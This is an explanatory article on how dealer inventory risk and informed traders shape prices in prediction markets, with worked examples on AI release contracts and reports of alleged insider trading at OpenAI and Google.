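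If the buyer was acting on an opinion, 18.4% is a fair summary of what the buyer and the dealer think. If the buyer was a fan of Corvid AI, or a rival company insuring itself against Corvid's success, the price is the dealer's 12% plus a charge for carrying the risk. The order book looks the same in both cases, so this view and the crowd's-probability view disagree mostly about why people trade with the dealer.

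### What makes the shift larger

The size of the shift depends heavily on how long the dealer expects to hold the position. Suppose the dealer in the example expects to buy back the contracts tomorrow, and the price typically moves by 2 cents a day. The relevant variance is then 0.0004, compared with 0.1056 for a contract held to settlement, and the share dealer's formula gives a shift of 0.02 cents instead of 5.3 cents. Bartlett and O'Hara found that makers in single-event markets usually hold to settlement, so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth for most AI contracts.

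The shift is also larger when there are few dealers, because each has to hold more of the position. If dealers with the same belief and risk tolerance split the 5,000 contracts equally, they price at 14.9% when there are two of them, 13.1% when there are five and 12.5% when there are ten. One dealer with a much higher risk tolerance could reduce the shift just as much, and a firm with a tolerance of $1 million would price at 12.05%. But *Dealer Inventory Behavior*, a study of dealers in NASDAQ shares, treats the relevant wealth as the part that a dealer devotes to a single stock. On that basis, a large trading firm that sets aside little money for AI questions would quote like a small one.

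Dealers could reduce the shift by hedging, but no asset tracks an AI contract. Dalen (2025), in *Toward Black-Scholes for Prediction Markets*, suggests offsetting part of a position with a related contract. For each contract sold, the dealer would buy roughly ρ × p₁(1 − p₁) / (p₂(1 − p₂)) related contracts, where p₁ is the price of the contract sold, p₂ is the price of the related one, and ρ is the correlation between movements in their log-odds. This assumes the two log-odds are equally volatile. With prices of 12 and 30 cents and a correlation of 0.6, a dealer who has sold 5,000 of the first contract would buy about 1,500 of the second. This protects against day-to-day price moves, but if the first event happens and the second doesn't, the dealer loses on both contracts at settlement.

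A dealer in AI contracts may also hold several that win or lose together. *Dealer Inventory Behavior* notes that for a dealer in many stocks, the relevant inventory is the sum of all holdings, each weighted by how closely its returns move with those of the stock in question.

Suppose the dealer has never traded the leaderboard contract but has sold 5,000 contracts that pay out if Corvid AI releases its next model by the end of May. The dealer thinks a release has a 30% chance, and that Corvid AI has a 36% chance of topping the leaderboard with the new model and less than 2% without it. If the dealer sells the leaderboard contract and Corvid AI comes top, they will probably lose on both contracts. The same exponential-utility calculation therefore gives a price of 15.9% for the leaderboard contract, although the dealer puts the chance of Corvid AI coming top at 12%.

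The price is 23.8% if the dealer has sold 5,000 of each contract, and 37.9% if it has sold 5,000 of each of three contracts that are certain to settle the same way. A position in something unrelated, such as the weather in Chicago, does not affect the price set by a dealer with exponential utility.

Correlation between contracts can also reduce a dealer's risk. When one company on a complete list has to win, a dealer who has sold 5,000 contracts on every company pays out $5,000 whichever one wins, and so has no reason to shift any of the prices. A dealer who has sold contracts only on the popular companies still risks a loss if one of them wins.

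### What makes it smaller

A rival dealer with no inventory can undercut one who has sold too much. Krause describes a 1983 result by Ho and Stoll in which the best quote on each side of the market equals the second-best dealer's reservation price. *Price formation and equilibrium liquidity in fragmented and centralized markets* (Biais, 1993) compares this to an open auction, where the winner only has to beat the runner-up.

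Suppose the short dealer, whose reservation price is 18.4 cents, faces one rival who also puts the probability at 12% and has no position. The rival would sell at 12 cents but only needs to undercut 18.4, so the ask stays just below 18.4. The short dealer would pay 18.4 cents but only needs to outbid 12, so the bid is just above 12. The midpoint is about 15.2, so half of the shift from 12 to 18.4 remains. If a second rival with no position joins, the two rivals push the ask down to about 12 and the shift disappears, apart from whatever each dealer charges for the risk of the new trade.

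This example assumes that dealers know each other's positions. According to Krause, Biais found that when dealers know only how likely their rivals are to hold various positions, quotes are the same on average but vary more. The dealer could also buy contracts directly from a rival, but Krause says this is worthwhile only if there are at least three dealers and their inventories differ by more than one or two standard orders, because otherwise waiting for a customer is cheaper.

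People who know that the chance is close to 12% can also correct the price by selling to the dealer. How far they move it depends on how much risk they will take. In the framework of *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*, a trader with a risk tolerance of $2,500 who believes the chance is 12% would sell the dealer 1,000 contracts. That reduces the dealer's short position to 4,000 and the price to 16.9 cents. The trader then has no reason to sell more, even if they come back straight away, because they would already lose about $820 if Corvid AI won.

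Four such traders would eventually bring the price to 14.9 cents, and ten to 13.6. *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (2014) reaches the same result for a wider class of beliefs, with traders who dislike risk more making smaller trades and so moving the price less. Only a trader who doesn't mind risk at all, and has enough money, would move the price all the way to their own belief in one trade.

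### Models built for prediction markets

Two recent papers adapt the share dealer's model to event contracts, and they have different implications for quotes near settlement.

Dalen's framework takes its name from the formula that gave options dealers a common way to quote prices. He lets the log-odds of a contract's price move at random, with occasional jumps when news arrives. He then puts log-odds in place of the share price in Avellaneda and Stoikov's formula:

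r = x − qγσ²(T − t),

where x is the log-odds of the midpoint and σ is now the volatility of the log-odds. The dealer sets a spread around r and converts both quotes back into cents. A constant spread in log-odds is narrower in cents when the price is close to 0 or 100. A spread of 0.4, for example, is 10 cents wide at even odds, 4.2 cents at a price of 12 cents and 0.8 at a price of 2 cents. Dalen recommends a minimum spread to stop the quotes getting too tight, and advises dealers to widen or withdraw them around news.

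Like the log-odds formula derived above, this one shifts the price on the log-odds scale in proportion to the dealer's position. But the shift shrinks to zero as t approaches T, which makes sense for a dealer who plans to have sold everything by then, and much less sense for one who still holds contracts when the result comes in. Dalen tested how well the framework forecasts volatility a minute ahead, mostly against simpler models on artificial data, and it did better on some measures and worse on others. The test did not cover whether real dealers quote this way or would profit from doing so.

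*Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (Feil and Nendel, 2026) treats settlement as a separate risk. The dealer in its model maximises expected profit minus two penalties. The first builds up over time with the variance in the value of the dealer's position as the price moves. The second applies at settlement and equals γ_T q²p(1 − p), where p is the last price before the result and γ_T sets how much the dealer dislikes holding contracts at the end. If γ_T is 1/(2τ), the settlement penalty shifts the reservation price by qp(1 − p)/τ, as in the simple approximation to the log-odds formula.

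With Feil and Nendel's settings, the settlement penalty raises the reservation price of a dealer who has sold 50 contracts by 2.5 cents at even odds, 1.1 cents at 12% and 0.1 cents at 1%. They chose the settings to illustrate the model, so the pattern is more informative than the exact amounts.

In their numerical results, spreads mostly narrow as settlement approaches, because they assume that customers become more sensitive to price. If the price is near 50 cents, spreads widen again at the very end, when the dealer has little time left to get rid of a new position. As the remaining time shrinks, inventory affects the quotes less through the penalty for price movements and more through the penalty for settlement.

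On this view, the effect of dealers' positions on AI contracts in the last hours before a leaderboard check would vary greatly from month to month. When one company is far ahead, its price is close to $1 and dealers' positions hardly change it in cents, but when two companies are nearly tied, the quotes are wide and depend heavily on what dealers hold. For a very unlikely event, even a small shift in cents can be a large fraction of the price, as in the 2% column of the table above.

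In the model, even dealers who hold nothing set a midpoint above the true probability for events below 50% and below it for events above 50%, which is the direction of the favourite-longshot bias. This result depends on Feil and Nendel's assumption that when a contract is cheap, fewer people accept a bid a given distance below the price than accept an ask the same distance above it. The dealer therefore moves the bid closer to the price. Feil and Nendel know of no systematic study of how orders on prediction markets respond to quotes.

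They compared their dealer with one who ignores inventory risk, using 10,000 simulated contracts that start at 50 cents. Their dealer's average profit was almost the same, but the standard deviation of profit was 10.34 instead of 28.11, and the average position at settlement was 15 contracts instead of about 49. The simulated dealer can reduce a position because buyers and sellers both keep arriving, whatever is about to happen to the price, but Bartlett and O'Hara's market makers rarely could.

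Lejmi (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, trained market-making programs using recorded orders from 417 Polymarket markets, with less encouraging results. In one design, one program quotes prices and another manages the inventory. Several of the programs lost less than a standard one trained on the same data, but none had a positive average result on markets it had not seen in training. Lejmi limited inventory with a cap and a stop on losses, because a penalty for holding contracts can teach a program that never quoting is safest. Lejmi notes that programs trained on real orders often learn this anyway, because they trade disproportionately with better-informed people.

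## The view that quotes already reflect what informed traders know

A dealer who has no position and doesn't mind risk may still set a bid far below their own estimate and an ask far above it, because the next customer may know more than they do. Someone who works at an AI laboratory and knows the launch date will buy if the price is too low and sell if it is too high, and the dealer loses either way. Economists call this adverse selection. On this view, dealers already allow for it, so the bid and the ask reflect what a sale or a purchase would reveal.

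### The ask and the bid as two probabilities

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that a bid-ask spread can arise solely because some customers know more than the dealer. Their dealer is indifferent to risk, has no costs and never runs out of cash or stock, and competition keeps the expected profit on every trade at zero. Customers arrive one at a time and can buy one unit, sell one unit or leave. Some have private information about the asset's value, and the rest trade for other reasons. The dealer can't tell them apart but knows how often each kind arrives.

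Suppose a dealer puts the chance of the Corvid AI release at 30%, and 20% of customers know whether it will happen. These informed traders buy YES if the release is coming and sell YES if not. The other 80% are equally likely to buy or sell.

Suppose there are 1,000 contracts like this one, each with a single customer, and the event happens in 300 of them. In those 300, the informed 20% of customers and half of the rest buy, which is 60%, or 180 buyers. In the other 700, only half of the uninformed customers buy, which is 40%, or 280 buyers. The event therefore happens for 180 of the 460 buyers, or 39.1%, and for 120 of the 540 sellers, or 22.2%.

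A dealer who expects to break even has to sell at 39.1 cents and buy at 22.2. In general, if π is the dealer's belief and μ is the share of informed customers,

ask = π(1 + μ) / (π(1 + μ) + (1 − π)(1 − μ))

bid = π(1 − μ) / (π(1 − μ) + (1 − π)(1 + μ)).

At an ask of 39.1 cents, the dealer earns an average of 9.1 cents from each of the 400 uninformed buyers and loses 60.9 cents to each of the 60 informed ones. The total gain and the total loss are each about $36.50.

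Although the spread is 17 cents wide, the dealer has a definite estimate of 30% and quotes without distorting it. Each quote is the probability the dealer would assign after a trade at that price. If someone buys, the dealer's estimate rises to 39.1%, and the next bid and ask are 30 and 49.1 cents. A wide spread in this model means that one trade would change the dealer's estimate a lot.

The midpoint in the example is 30.7 cents, close to the dealer's belief. The match is worse when there are more informed traders or the event is unlikely, as the table shows.

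| Share of customers who know | Belief 30%: bid / ask | Midpoint | Belief 5%: bid / ask | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27.9 / 32.1 | 30.0 | 4.5 / 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 22.2 / 39.1 | 30.7 | 3.4 / 7.3 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 12.5 / 56.3 | 34.4 | 1.7 / 13.6 | 7.7 |

The bid and ask are equally far from the dealer's belief in log-odds, so a reader can calculate that belief from the quotes. The first Corvid AI order book had a bid of 31 cents and an ask of 40. The implied belief is 35.4%, almost the same as the midpoint, and the implied share of informed customers is about 10%. For a contract with a bid of 1 cent and an ask of 6, the implied belief is 2.5%, while the midpoint is 3.5 cents. The calculation attributes the whole spread to informed customers, but real dealers also charge for risk and for their time.

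Glosten and Milgrom proved that successive trade prices have no predictable direction. In their model, the last price is the dealer's estimate after the last trade, so it is a well-calibrated probability as long as the dealer is right about the mix of customers. When a dealer instead adjusts prices to get rid of an unwanted position, the price tends to drift back once the position is gone. Glosten and Milgrom point out that such reversals can help separate the part of the spread that covers costs and profits from the part due to adverse selection.

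Trades bring the price towards the truth, but slowly. In the 30% example, each purchase multiplies the dealer's odds by 1.5 and each sale divides them by 1.5. If the release is coming, purchases lead sales by ten after an average of 50 customers, and that lead brings the dealer's estimate to 96%. An AI contract with a handful of trades a day might settle before then.

The market can also break down. Suppose uninformed buyers will pay up to 40 cents. If 20% of customers are informed, the ask is 39.1 cents and the uninformed still buy. If 25% are informed, the dealer must ask 41.7 cents to break even, and the uninformed buyers leave. Everyone still willing to buy then knows that the event will happen, so the dealer would lose money selling for less than $1. Glosten and Milgrom note that a closed market tends to stay closed until the insiders go away or their information gets out, because without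 trades the dealer learns nothing from customers.

### How a large order moves the price

Glosten and Milgrom's customers trade one unit at a time, but people with inside information usually want to trade more. Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) models how much they would trade. In the model, a single insider knows what the asset will be worth, and noise traders buy and sell random amounts. Competing market makers see only the total order and set the price to the asset's expected value given that total.

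Let p₀ be the starting price, σᵥ the standard deviation of the asset's value, and σᵤ the standard deviation of the noise traders' net order. If the insider orders x and the noise traders order u, the price is

p = p₀ + λ(x + u), where λ = σᵥ / (2σᵤ).

λ is the price impact of each unit. The insider knows that buying raises the price, so someone who knows that the value is v chooses x to maximise (v − p₀ − λx)x. The answer is x = (v − p₀)/(2λ), which on average moves the price half of the way to v. The market makers expect this, and the formula for λ is the only one consistent with both sides' behaviour.

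A contract that costs 30 cents and pays $1 or nothing has a standard deviation of 45.8 cents. If the noise traders' net order has a standard deviation of 1,000 contracts, a net purchase of 100 moves the price by 2.3 cents under Kyle's formula. An employee who knows that the AI model will ship buys about 1,530 contracts, expecting to push the price to 65 cents and make a profit of about $535. These numbers are approximate because Kyle assumed a normally distributed value, so a large enough order could push the price above $1 in his formula.

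In Kyle's model, if noise trading doubles, λ halves. The insider trades twice as much and makes twice the profit, and the price is just as accurate. Extra casual trading in an AI contract would therefore make it easier to trade without making its price a better forecast. This result depends on the insider not minding risk.

Noise traders also hide the insider from the market makers. Over many rounds of trading, the insider spreads the purchases out. In the limit of continuous trading, prices absorb the information at a constant rate and reflect all of it by the end. On this account, the price of a release contract would climb over the weeks before a launch without any announcement. If several employees knew the same date, each would have a reason to buy before the others, and the price would probably move faster.

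### A bookmaker's defence against insiders

The economist Hyun Song Shin applied the same idea to betting in the early 1990s. A bookmaker sells bets on every runner but does not buy them back, so its only protection against insiders is to charge more.

Shin supposed that insiders who know the winner place a share z of all the money. Everyone else bets on each runner in proportion to its chance of winning. If the runners' chances are p₁, p₂ and so on, the bookmaker who expects to break even charges

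price of runner i = sᵢ × (s₁ + s₂ + …), where sᵢ = √(z pᵢ + (1 − z) pᵢ²).

Take four companies competing to top a leaderboard, with insiders placing 2% of the money.

| Company | True chance | Shin's price | Price as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 62.1 cents | 58.8% |
| B | 30% | 31.5 cents | 29.9% |
| C | 8% | 9.1 cents | 8.6% |
| D | 2% | 2.9 cents | 2.7% |

The prices add up to 105.6 cents. The contract on company A is priced 3% above A's chance of winning, and the contract on company D is priced 45% above D's. If A wins, about 3% of the money bet on it came from insiders, but if D wins, about half did. A reader who divides each price by the total, a common way to remove a bookmaker's margin, still overestimates D's chance by more than a third.

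Shin's bookmaker therefore produces a favourite-longshot bias even when everyone's beliefs are accurate. On an exchange, the effect should be strongest in the prices that buyers of cheap contracts accept, because a dealer who raises the ask also lowers the bid. But this effect can't fully explain the bias on Kalshi, because Bürgi and colleagues found that makers also lost money on cheap contracts. A maker who properly allowed for insiders would have bid low enough to break even.

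### Bets placed before OpenAI's launches

AI releases fit these models well because the announcement ends the staff's advantage over the public. An employee of Corvid AI who knew that the model would ship on time could buy all 1,800 YES contracts in the first order book for $815 and make $985 at the market makers' expense.

OpenAI released its language model GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. The Information, a technology news site, reported that a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet in the week before the release that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. Four of them made more than $13,000 in total.

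Larger bets came in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025, when 13 wallets that had never traded before bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome, according to the data company Unusual Whales. Wired published the analysis in February 2026, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes it at length. Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspicious, going back to March 2023. They include bets on the launch dates of GPT-5 and of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed chief executive Sam Altman, a new wallet bet that he would return. It made over $16,000 and never traded again.

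These are suspicions based on patterns. Unusual Whales looked at each account's age, trading history and bet sizes, which don't show where the owner works. One person can own many wallets, and a well-timed bet may follow a public hint or copy another trader. The 13 wallets are stronger evidence than the GPT-5.2 accounts because luck is a less likely explanation for so many newcomers with so much money.

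The one confirmed case at an AI company was at OpenAI. Fidji Simo, then its chief executive of applications, told staff in early 2026 that the company had fired an employee who had used its confidential information "in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)". OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so nobody outside the company can connect the dismissal to any of the flagged wallets.

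Insiders pose more risk to dealers on some AI contracts than on others. A company's staff probably do not know in January whether it will announce AGI in December, so a dealer faces little risk from them early in the year. As a release date becomes settled inside a company, more people know it, which widens the spread in Glosten and Milgrom's model. The spread on a release contract should therefore be widest shortly before the deadline, unless public news has already made the result clear.

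### The case against a Google engineer

US prosecutors have not publicly charged anyone over a bet on an AI milestone. The closest case concerns a technology company's search rankings. On 27 May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed a criminal complaint charging Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with one count each of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission filed a civil complaint the same day, seeking remedies including restitution, financial penalties and a trading ban (CFTC, 2026).

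In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Spagnuolo used an internal tool marked "Google Confidential" to look up data for Google's 2025 Year in Search, an annual list of popular searches. Prosecutors say that a Polymarket account they attribute to him, AlphaRaccoon, then risked about $2.75 million between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. No court has ruled on the allegations.

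*Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (Sidley, 2026), a law firm's summary of both complaints, describes nearly perfect results on about 25 contracts. The account allegedly first bet that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would be the most-searched person, then switched to the singer D4vd after the internal data changed. *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (Allyn, 2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, most Polymarket traders gave D4vd almost no chance at the time.

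Those figures suggest that most of the money went to bets on likelier outcomes. If nearly every bet won, a $1.2 million profit on $2.75 million implies an average price of about 70 cents. The complaint also describes bets that certain people would not appear in the rankings, and a dealer who considers such contracts safe can lose to an insider on them too.

Google put Spagnuolo on leave. A spokesperson said the tool was available to all employees but that betting on confidential information was a serious breach of company policy. Spagnuolo did not enter a plea at the first court appearance, and the judge set a $2.25 million bond, according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026).

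On 2 September, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to a Wired article quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). They argued that the bets were ordinary gambling rather than swaps, the class of financial contract that the commodities charge depends on, but did not flatly deny that he had profited from internal information. They also argued that US law does not reach an Italian citizen in Zurich using a platform run from Panama, and that the information had no commercial value to Google. News outlets had reported no ruling on the motion by early December 2026.

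The argument about commercial value relies on a July 2025 ruling in which a federal appeals court overturned the wire fraud conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, a former executive at the digital art marketplace OpenSea. The court held that confidential business information counts as property only if it has economic value to the business. Sidley thinks prosecutors wrote the Google complaint with that ruling in mind, since the complaint emphasizes the advertising revenue that a surprise announcement brings in.

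Courts have not agreed on what counts as a swap. In November 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that the sports contracts of another platform, Novig, are not swaps (Tupikova, 2026, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*). The question is also open in the case of a US soldier accused of using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Jury selection in that case began on 7 December (ABC News, 2026, *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets*).

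Sidley considers the swap argument weaker in the Google case than in the soldier's case, because Maduro's fall could affect oil prices, while the search rankings mostly affect Google. By that reasoning, an AI launch would fall between the two, because a major release can move other companies' share prices and its date is valuable to the company that sets it.

### Whether insiders make the price better

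Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has defended trading by people with private information, telling Axios in 2025 that Polymarket "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". Kalshi holds that a regulated exchange must ban insider trading, and in February 2026 it barred two people over it, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Polymarket has since changed its rules to forbid trading by people who may have confidential information about an event or could influence its outcome, as Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*.

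In Glosten and Milgrom's model, a larger share of informed traders widens the spread but makes each trade more informative. In the 30% example, raising that share from 5% to 20% widens the spread from 4 cents to 17. It also makes each trade about 16 times as informative, measured by the average reduction in the outcome's variance. The price therefore approaches the truth faster with more informed traders, unless the wider spread drives away roughly 15 of every 16 customers.

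Real dealers are less patient than the one in the model. They don't know how many insiders there are, and they usually can't hedge or resell a bad position before settlement. A dealer who has lost to 13 new wallets may stop quoting OpenAI launches. The next launch contract would then have a thinner order book, and both informed and uninformed traders could move its price more easily.

The insiders' information may also arrive too late to be much use. The suspicious browser bets came within 40 hours of the launch, but someone planning around a release wants to know the chance months ahead, when insiders may know little more than the public. If dealers stay away throughout because they expect to lose at the end, the price gets worse early on and better only in the final two days.

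Insiders can also change the outcome. An engineer who holds NO contracts on a release might find reasons to delay it, and an executive who holds YES contracts on an AGI announcement could make the announcement. The price would then be accurate partly because of the bet. Coplan's argument about revealing information does not cover this case.

Enforcement could reverse all of these effects. If companies dismiss staff who bet, dealers have less to fear and can quote narrower spreads, but the price will be slower to reflect a launch date the company has already settled. The size of the change depends on how many insiders the rules deter. According to Sidley, a leading platform said in June 2026 that it would make some users verify their employer before trading in contracts at high risk of insider trading. Insiders could get around such a check by using a friend's account.

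Other traders look for insiders too. Polymarket's ledger is public, and Discord users told each other to copy AlphaRaccoon's bets before Google published its list. Copying brings a suspected insider's information into the price faster than in Kyle's model, where the insider trades unnoticed. But a rich trader with a new wallet and no inside information could move the price of a contract on an AI release by looking like an employee.

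## What trading records show about makers' influence on prices

Under both of these views, a burst of buying raises the price. The price moves away from the event's probability if dealers raise their quotes because they have sold more YES contracts than they want, and towards it if they raise them because the buyers may know something.

Bartlett and O'Hara ran the largest test of which effect dominates. They used Kalshi's records from July 2021 to 11 March 2026 and kept 41.6 million trades in 478,167 markets. Of those markets, 15,516 were single-name and the rest were broad-based. Kalshi records whether the taker in each trade bought YES or NO. Because every market settles at $1 or nothing, Bartlett and O'Hara could also calculate what the maker earned on each trade, assuming that makers hold their positions until settlement.

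### Splitting price impact into lasting and temporary parts

Bartlett and O'Hara divided each market's history into five-minute intervals. For each interval they calculated takers' net purchases, which are the YES contracts that takers bought minus the NO contracts. They then estimated Kyle's λ, the price impact of each contract, by fitting this equation to each market:

change in log-odds of the price = a + λ × net purchases.

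The analysis measured price moves in log-odds because a one-cent move means much more at 5 cents than at 50. Only 14,801 markets met the minimum of trades in at least 50 intervals.

λ was clearly higher in single-name markets, even after they allowed for price and trading volume. Their figures imply an average of about 0.0002 per contract in that group, roughly twice the level in comparable broad-based markets. At that rate, net purchases of 1,000 contracts would move a 50-cent price to 55 cents. The difference between the groups was about a third as large in markets with at least 500 active intervals.

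To separate lasting from temporary effects, they used a method that the economists Lawrence Glosten and Lawrence Harris published in 1988. It adds a second term to the equation:

change in log-odds of the price = a + γ₁ × N + γ₂ × (N − previous N),

where N is net purchases in the current interval and "previous N" is the figure for the interval before. Suppose takers buy 1,000 contracts in one interval and none in the next, and the price rises by 5 cents and then falls back by 2. The equation attributes the 3 cents that remain to γ₁ and the 2 cents that disappear to γ₂.

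γ₂ was close to zero on average. It was statistically significant in 7% of markets, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Bartlett and O'Hara conclude that nearly all of the price impact is information. They add that makers who hold their positions until settlement have no inventory effect to reverse.

### Why a dealer's position can look like information

That last point weakens the conclusion. A maker who never unwinds a position has no reason to lower the quotes again, so the position's effect on the price would last too.

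In the log-odds formula for a dealer's reservation price, the log-odds rise by N/τ when takers buy N contracts, where τ is the dealer's risk tolerance. Fitting the Glosten-Harris equation to this dealer's prices would give γ₁ = 1/τ and γ₂ = 0, so all of the price impact would look lasting even though the dealer had learned nothing. A dealer with a risk tolerance of $5,000 would produce an impact of 0.0002 per contract, so the size of the estimate does not rule out that the impact comes from risk tolerance alone.

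The result is the same if the dealer does unwind. When sellers arrive, the dealer buys contracts back and the price falls by N/τ, but the equation treats this fall as the impact of the new sales. γ₂ measures only the part of a price move that disappears when the buying stops. It can miss some of that too, because each price change is measured from the start to the end of an interval, so a reversal between two intervals does not affect either figure.

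Two Kalshi contracts on who would attend the 2026 Super Bowl show that a price can persist because of information or because of mistaken optimism. The price for Jeff Bezos fell from about 70 cents to 30 after his stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event and students bought NO, and it did not quickly recover. The price for the actor Mark Wahlberg opened at about 77 cents and stayed near that level until the day of the game. Neither man attended. Some of the buyers in Wahlberg's market may have relied on his having gone in 2017, 2019 and 2022.

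An experiment gives more direct evidence that uninformed trades can have lasting effects. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, moved prices at random in 817 markets and then recorded them every hour. After 60 days, the effects had partly faded but were still visible. They were weaker in markets with more traders, more volume or an outside source of probability estimates.

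Tracking prices from trade to trade gives a different split between lasting and temporary price movement. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, studied 6,223 Polymarket markets and found that, in the median market, about 45% of the price movement after a trade was lasting. Both results can be right, because Bartlett and O'Hara's method counts a price that rises and falls back within five minutes as unchanged. The larger temporary part is not good evidence of inventory pressure, because the trade price also goes up and down when takers buy at the ask and then sell at the bid, even if no maker changes a quote.

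### Tests that use the outcome

Bartlett and O'Hara have a stronger argument that makers respond to information, based on how each market settled. They sorted the intervals by whether takers, on net, bought the side that eventually won, and estimated λ separately for each group. A dealer who changes quotes only because of inventory should react equally to both kinds of purchase.

In single-name markets, λ was 0.000567 when takers were on the winning side and 0.000038 when they were on the losing side. 1,000 net purchases would raise the price of a 50-cent contract by about 14 cents in the first case and 1 cent in the second. Inventory pressure alone cannot explain this gap.

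However, the gap does not show that takers had private information, because it was almost as large in weather markets (0.000568 against 0.000139), where nobody has inside knowledge of tomorrow's temperature. Makers and takers can both see the latest reading, and a price that follows it will tend to move towards the right answer while people are buying the winning side. Someone who wants a probability has little reason to care whether the information was public or private, as long as the price reflects it.

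The true inventory effect could be larger than the losing-side figure of 0.000038 per contract. In sports markets, that figure is slightly negative. Taker buying would never lower prices through inventory pressure alone, so something else must be pulling the estimate down. One possibility is that takers buy while bad news is pushing the price down.

The weather markets also show signs of trading pressure that doesn't reflect information. The losing-side λ was 0.000233 in the least-traded third of these markets and 0.000060 in the most-traded third. After very one-sided buying of YES, the event happened 39.7% of the time, compared with 65.8% after one-sided buying of NO. Bartlett and O'Hara think that traders all react to the same forecast at once and overwhelm thin order books. In a thin order book, a few makers have to take the other side, so their reluctance to hold more contracts may partly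 explain why the price moves.

The next test asks whether one-sided buying warns makers that they are about to lose money. It adapts VPIN, a measure of how unbalanced trading is, from the share and futures markets. The steps are:

1. Divide a market's trades into blocks of $500.
2. For each block, take the difference between the money spent on YES and on NO, and divide it by the total.
3. Average the result over the previous 20 blocks. Zero means balanced trading and 1 means that everyone bought the same side.
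4. Compare this average with what makers earn on the next block.

The analysis included only blocks with an average price between 30 and 70 cents. Once a result becomes obvious, everyone buys the winning side, and including those trades would make the measure look better at predicting losses than it is.

In single-name markets, makers earned between $36 and $46 a block in the four-fifths of blocks that followed the most balanced trading, but lost an average of $12 a block in the fifth that followed the most one-sided trading. Within that fifth, the event happened 35.9% of the time after mostly YES buying and 22.0% of the time after mostly NO buying. Broad-based markets showed no such pattern.

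This is good evidence against a pure inventory effect. If one-sided buying had pushed prices too high because makers were reluctant to sell more, makers who sold at those prices should have earned more than usual. But the result comes from only 534 single-name markets with enough trading at mid-range prices, and makers' losses were concentrated where trading was most one-sided.

Qin and Yang found much weaker signals across Polymarket. The first large trades in a market were on the winning side 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.2% for all trades. Runs of three or more large trades in the same direction did no better than average. Qin and Yang did not separate questions about one company or person from the rest, so the signal in those markets could be stronger than the overall figures suggest.

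### How makers profit

Makers in single-name markets face better-informed traders, but they earn more per contract than makers in broad-based markets. The spread does not explain their higher earnings. Bartlett and O'Hara put the average half-spread, the distance from the midpoint to the bid or ask, at about 3 cents. At a price of 50 cents, that covers a maker's losses if up to 6% of takers know the result. If 20% of takers knew, the half-spread would have to be 10 cents, as in Glosten and Milgrom's model.

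| Per contract, before fees | Single-name | Broad-based |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contracts on which the maker wins | 63.4% | 53.9% |
| Average gain on a win | 16.34 cents | 24.21 cents |
| Average loss on a loss | 23.13 cents | 26.59 cents |
| Average profit | 1.91 cents | 0.82 cents |

Makers in single-name markets lose more when they lose than they gain when they win, so they would lose 3.40 cents a contract if they won only half the time. Their profits are also uneven across these markets, with a mean of $306 per market and a median of $4.48.

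Makers win so often because takers overpay for YES. In single-name markets, about 61% of the contracts that takers bought were YES, and about 68% of trading was in markets that settled NO. If takers' choices had been unrelated to the results, makers would have won 53.8% of the time. They won more often than that because takers were more likely to buy YES in markets that settled NO than in markets that settled YES.

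J. Becker had already described an "Optimism Tax" on Kalshi in *Microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets* (2025). According to Bartlett and O'Hara, Becker showed that YES contracts do worse than NO contracts across the whole price range, and that the effects were strongest in sport and entertainment. This differs from the favourite-longshot bias, which makes high-priced contracts too cheap.

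In the single-name markets, YES prices averaged 4.5 percentage points above the rate at which the events happened. The gap was widest near the middle of the price range, where contracts priced in the forties paid out 37% of the time, 8.6 points below their average price. In broad-based markets, the average gap was 0.2 points.

Makers protecting themselves against informed traders cannot explain this overpricing, because makers who allowed only for that risk would break even and their prices would be right on average. Optimistic takers could explain it, but only if makers were short of money or averse to risk. Otherwise, makers would compete to sell YES until the price matched the probability.

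Bartlett and O'Hara split makers' profits by side to explain why no maker sells only YES. Selling only YES would have earned makers $9.91 million in total, more than twice the $4.58 million they earned from both sides. But the profits would have varied more than three times as much from market to market, and the worst fifth of markets all settled YES. Buying some YES contracts protects makers against those losses. This is an inventory argument, because it assumes makers care about the risk of the positions they hold.

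A rough calculation suggests that this could explain most of the overpricing if one dealer held makers' whole position, but little of it if ten dealers shared it. The average single-name market traded about 16,750 contracts. With takers' usual mix of YES and NO, that leaves makers short about 3,650 YES contracts. Suppose one dealer with a risk tolerance of $10,000 holds that whole position and thinks the event has a 37% chance. The log-odds formula gives a price of 45.8 cents, close to what takers paid for contracts in the forties. If ten such dealers share the position, the price is only 37.9 cents. A few large markets also raise the average volume, with the 41 contracts on Super Bowl guests making up about 15% of the group's trading.

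Makers' positions could therefore explain most of the gap only if a few risk-averse makers held most of the contracts. The effects of optimism and inventory may also combine, with optimistic takers creating the demand and makers charging to hold the other side.

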